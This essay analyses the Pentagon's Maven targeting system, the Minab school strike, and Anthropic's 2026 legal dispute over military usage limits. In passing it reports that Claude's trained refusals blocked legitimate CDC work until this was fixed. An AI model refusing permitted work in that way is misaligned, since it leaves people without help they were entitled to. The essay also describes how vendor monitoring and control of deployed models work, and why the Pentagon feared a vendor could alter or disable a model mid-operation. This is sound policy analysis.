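So the danger to civilians grew even after allowing for the larger number of strikes, but the table alone does not show that Maven was the cause. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where commanders no longer had to meet the earlier standard of near certainty before a strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which Shabibi concedes makes firm conclusions "nigh impossible". Still, the comparison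 undercuts the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, because Somalia is the only place with published before-and-after figures, and they show no sign of improvement.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that 157 people were killed, including 123 children (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). A separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 had died. The attack was the deadliest reported strike of the war (Frankel, 2026, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*).

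According to Just Security, the school shared a block with buildings that the Revolutionary Guards' navy used, and those buildings were a lawful target. American databases listed the school as part of the military site, although by 2017 it had separate entrances and walls between it and the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

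Torpey summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much trust in Maven. Staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list that had once taken hours took minutes. Some users at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why.

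Three of CNN's sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officers ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN's own report, carried by KEYT, attributes the decision to senior commanders rushing to provide targets at the start of the war. This is compatible with the account of misplaced trust if commanders overrode the alerts while lower-ranking staff assumed that Maven had flagged no problem, though only the review itself could confirm that.

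Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people entirely. Human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed wrong, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision check that compares satellite images for changes. That check might well have found the new walls, but the records the reviewers had gave them little reason to ask for it.

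The argument over whether to blame people or AI is partly about words. In none of these accounts did Maven misread an image or order the attack. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final decision, and he is probably right. The reported problem is that people treated a recommendation as if somebody had already checked it. When a person approves a recommendation without checking it, the system still counts as decision support, but the approval doesn't protect anyone.

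Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. This is a fair defence against the charge that Maven malfunctioned, but it weakens Palantir's pitch that its software protects civilians, because a system that isn't responsible for finding errors in the intelligence can't offer much protection against them. Palantir has since added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies, but there are no public figures on how many real errors they find or how many false alarms they raise.

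The military had also lost most of the people whose job was to prevent such strikes. Civilian-harm teams across the Pentagon had shrunk by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. Palantir did not make those cuts, but they weaken the argument that software frees staff to exercise judgement, because the military has to keep the staff for that to happen.

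The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime and said the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. Human Rights Watch had already argued in March, in *Iran* (2026), that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take feasible precautions. The school was on Google Maps, so it is hard to argue that verification was infeasible, even at 29 minutes a target.

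The Pentagon has been slow to publish its findings. Within two weeks, a preliminary inquiry pointed to American responsibility, a US official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed to The Washington Post (2026). President Trump had publicly blamed Iran. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By September the report had been nearly complete for months. News emerged in October that officials planned to hold it until after the midterm elections (Common Dreams, 2026, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*). As of 23 October, the Pentagon had neither published the report nor announced a release date, according to EconoTimes.

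One strike is too little evidence to estimate an error rate for 13,000 targets, and an outdated database entry could have led to the same children's deaths without any AI. Maven seems to have added speed and a false sense that the target had been vetted. Automatic re-checking could help with both, since a computer can compare a target with a public map almost instantly. But if CNN's sources are right, alerts already existed for the Minab target and commanders went ahead anyway. More alerts won't help unless an unresolved alert blocks the strike. The more false alarms the software raises, the harder it will be to persuade a commander in a hurry to accept that rule.

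## Should AI labs sell to militaries, and who sets the limits?

The Pentagon holds that the elected government decides, within the law, what a language model may do inside a system like Maven. Anthropic wants to sell to the military but keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. Some critics think AI labs should not supply militaries at all. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who sets the limits, first in contract talks and then in court. The court records show in unusual detail what effect a lab's limits have once a military has the model.

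### The three positions

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the Pentagon's case on X on 27 February, writing that his department "must have full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the fate of the armed forces. Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of the two cases that followed, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), reproduced the post. Outside government, the America First Policy Institute's statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) objected to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The democratic argument is good because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

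The weak point of "any lawful use" is the word "lawful". No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways "existing law was not written to address". Where Congress has not legislated, "any lawful use" leaves the Pentagon largely free to set the limits on its own use of the software.

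Amodei accepted in his public statement of 26 February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He still refused to let Claude be used for lethal autonomous warfare because he thought it could not yet do this reliably, an objection that might lapse as models improve. He also refused its use for mass surveillance, partly because of reliability but mostly because of concerns about democratic values, which a better model would not resolve.

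Both limits are narrow. Anthropic allowed decision support, so neither would have kept Claude out of the bombing of Iran or a strike like the one at Minab.

Some critics oppose any sale to militaries. Google employees who protested against Project Maven in 2018 wrote that their company "should not be in the business of war". *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, makes a more technical case. It argues that policymakers have concentrated on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected intelligence and targeting, where militaries already use AI. It also argues that commercial models learn from personal data, and that developers cannot reliably stop people from using that data to find and track others. The models also give an enemy new ways to attack the military systems that depend on them. The paper concludes that it may be necessary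 to "insulate military AI systems and personal data from commercial foundation models". A military could still build its own models from its own data, so the paper's argument is more against selling commercial models to militaries than against military AI.

### The clause and the refusal

The dispute began in autumn 2025 with talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

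Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude its products from national security systems on the grounds that it endangered them. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential.

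Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth also barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Iran war began a day later, and Claude was reportedly still running inside Maven.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who described Anthropic as a "hostile party". The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about their latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Few officials would be close to a deal with a company they believed might sabotage them, though the negotiation and the designation may simply not have been coordinated.

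Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", far more than the $200 million ceiling on its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with a blacklisted supplier.

### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, as the company explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The California case concerned a defence procurement law that defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The case in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case on 27 August. The appeals court ruled against it by two votes to one on 25 September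 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon saw as essential |
| Chance to respond | Denied | Prompt notice and a fair chance |
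| Evidence of a security risk | Claude no riskier than other "black box" models | "Ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion |
| Outcome | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from Pentagon systems stands |

The different statutes explain only part of the conflict. A law about sabotage by an adversary is a poor fit for a supplier that published its objections and offered to help the customer move to a competitor. But the courts also disagreed about motive, which has little to do with the wording of either statute. Lin relied on Michael's complaints about Anthropic's conduct "through the press" and on the timing, one day after Amodei's public statement. The appeals court's majority saw a contract dispute. There is evidence for both readings. Hegseth's deadline was about the clause, but a contract dispute alone hardly explains an order to every military contractor to cut all business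 with the company.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. He also took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for using dictionary definitions of key terms when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

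Neither court required the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin left it free to choose another supplier by lawful means, and her order mainly helps Anthropic with civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects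 the full court to take the case because it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction, and a rehearing would reopen the question without guaranteeing a different result.

### What a usage policy can enforce

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit", which the company could not enforce technologically. Once Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, and it cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses it. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the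 Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using.

These facts make the Pentagon's main fear less plausible. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The government's lawyers later backed away from most of that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly change a model before delivering it. That is possible in principle, but the same risk applies to every supplier of a model whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

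Michael had a better point about the contract itself. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to phone the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to do that in a crisis. But the software would still have worked for a commander who skipped the call, even though skipping it would have broken the contract.

The same facts are awkward for Anthropic, which had promised that Claude would not take part in lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans but had no direct way to tell whether the Pentagon was observing those limits. Opponents of selling can fairly say that if nobody at the lab can check a limit, the lab is trusting the customer to keep it. A contractual limit still has some value, because an officer or contractor who knows about a breach can report it and a court can enforce the terms,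 but secrecy makes both unlikely.

Developers can build one kind of limit into the model itself by training it to refuse certain requests. The appeals court's majority noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users wanted. The example in Lin's order is from 2025, when staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency, were using the ordinary commercial Claude and it refused some of their prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix the problem. Trained refusals can therefore get in the way of legitimate work, though nothing in Lin's account suggests that Anthropic intended this one to. Refusals are also a crude way to enforce a policy on autonomous weapons, because a model asked to label a vehicle usually can't determine whether a person will check the label before a weapon fires.

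OpenAI chose a different arrangement for its classified work. Its published agreement accepts use for all lawful purposes, although OpenAI lists mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons among its own red lines. OpenAI's cloud checks should let it see more than Anthropic could. In an internal memorandum that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was hardly neutral, having just lost the customer to a competitor, but his criticism raises a fair question about whether OpenAI may block a lawful use when its checks find that it crosses a red line. If OpenAI can, the Pentagon has given it more practical power over operations than Anthropic ever had; otherwise, the red line adds little to the law.

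The terms for Google and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, are harder to judge. Hegseth's January order requires the clause in every AI contract, so both companies have presumably accepted it. He also told Amodei that the Pentagon's other vendors had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. It is unclear whether either company also negotiated its own safeguards.

### The arguments over selling

People who work on AI safety have argued about this trade since at least November 2024, when a post on the Effective Altruism Forum drew attention to Anthropic's deal with Palantir. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has long funded AI safety work. Hegseth brought the movement into the dispute when he accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'".

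A common argument for selling is that a careful lab can influence a military from the inside, but Anthropic could not keep two restrictions that had been in force for two years. Its position was about as good as any lab could hope for. It had a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its government customers had given it only positive feedback outside the talks over restrictions. Michael later admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, which suggests how much the Pentagon needed Anthropic.

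Asking questions also proved risky. An Anthropic executive had mentioned Claude's use in a military operation to a software vendor, and Michael cited this as evidence of hostility, although Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to that use. A supplier that can't safely ask how a customer uses its product has little influence over that use. The Pentagon did, however, exchange draft terms with Anthropic for three months, and the company's engineers may have improved how officials test and use models in ways outsiders can't see.

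The other common argument is that if a careful lab refuses, a less careful one will sell instead. That prediction was right, but it justifies selling only if the careful lab behaves differently once it has the contract. Anthropic did so for a while by keeping its two limits, and lost the work as a result.

Opponents reply that military sales lead labs to weaken their promises, and Anthropic's record partly supports them. In 2023 its policy ruled out "battlefield management applications". By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, and it then offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions. It risked billions of dollars to keep two limits, but by then it no longer insisted on restricting targeting.

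The arms-race argument is harder to test. Opponents fear that each American sale gives China a reason to move faster with fewer safeguards, while supporters answer that China's military will use AI whatever American labs do. The ChatBIT researchers' use of Llama is evidence for the supporters' claim that China would take part anyway, but it is little help in judging pace, which is what an arms race mostly affects. Panetta and his allies make a third argument, that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI. Nobody has good evidence on the size of any of these effects.

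The government's own case gives opponents some of their best evidence on reliability. Michael wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation". At the appeal hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. So if unpredictability is a reason to keep Claude out of military systems, the same concern applies to whatever replaces it. Supporters can answer that the Pentagon tests models before using them and that a person approves each strike. Testing helps, but human review did not catch the error at Minab.

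### Maven without Claude

The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months. Michael said in June that the move to other suppliers was roughly two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. By 10 September he said it was about 90 per cent complete and that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In early October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

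Maven now appears to run on more than one language model. Michael said its users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He did not say which model does which job. Google's Gemini is also going onto classified networks, though it is unclear whether Maven uses it. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini at the end of August on the portal where the dispute began (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

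Palantir's Shyam Sankar told CBS that the Pentagon's switch away from Anthropic's models had not disrupted operations, according to *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026). Sankar and Michael both had reasons to make the switch sound painless, and user preferences don't measure accuracy. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. But the official attributed the difference to the government portal's lack of agents and email access, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude was the better model.

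On this evidence, a single lab's refusal does not keep language models out of targeting. It set the Pentagon's work back some months and pushed it towards using several suppliers, so the next refusal will disrupt it less. Refusing can still make sense for a lab that wants no part in a particular use. It also brought the terms of these contracts before judges and the public, which quiet acceptance would not have done.

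Anthropic's refusal did not change the Pentagon's terms, largely because other companies were ready to take the work. Hegseth told Amodei he had "many other vendors to choose from". Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and 38 people from major AI companies warned in California that the government's actions would "chill" professional debate about AI's risks. Their employers still took the contracts. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's two limits in binding terms, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, go without the best American models, or try to compel a supplier.

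The labs would have struggled to stay united, though. Each could win business by breaking with the others, and a formal agreement among competitors might conflict with antitrust law. After the designation, every lab could also see that refusing might cost it far more than the contract was worth. Even if all the labs that host their own models had kept refusing, the Pentagon could have downloaded Llama or carried out Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act. Congress could deal with these problems by writing the two limits into law. Elected officials would then have set the limits, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used.
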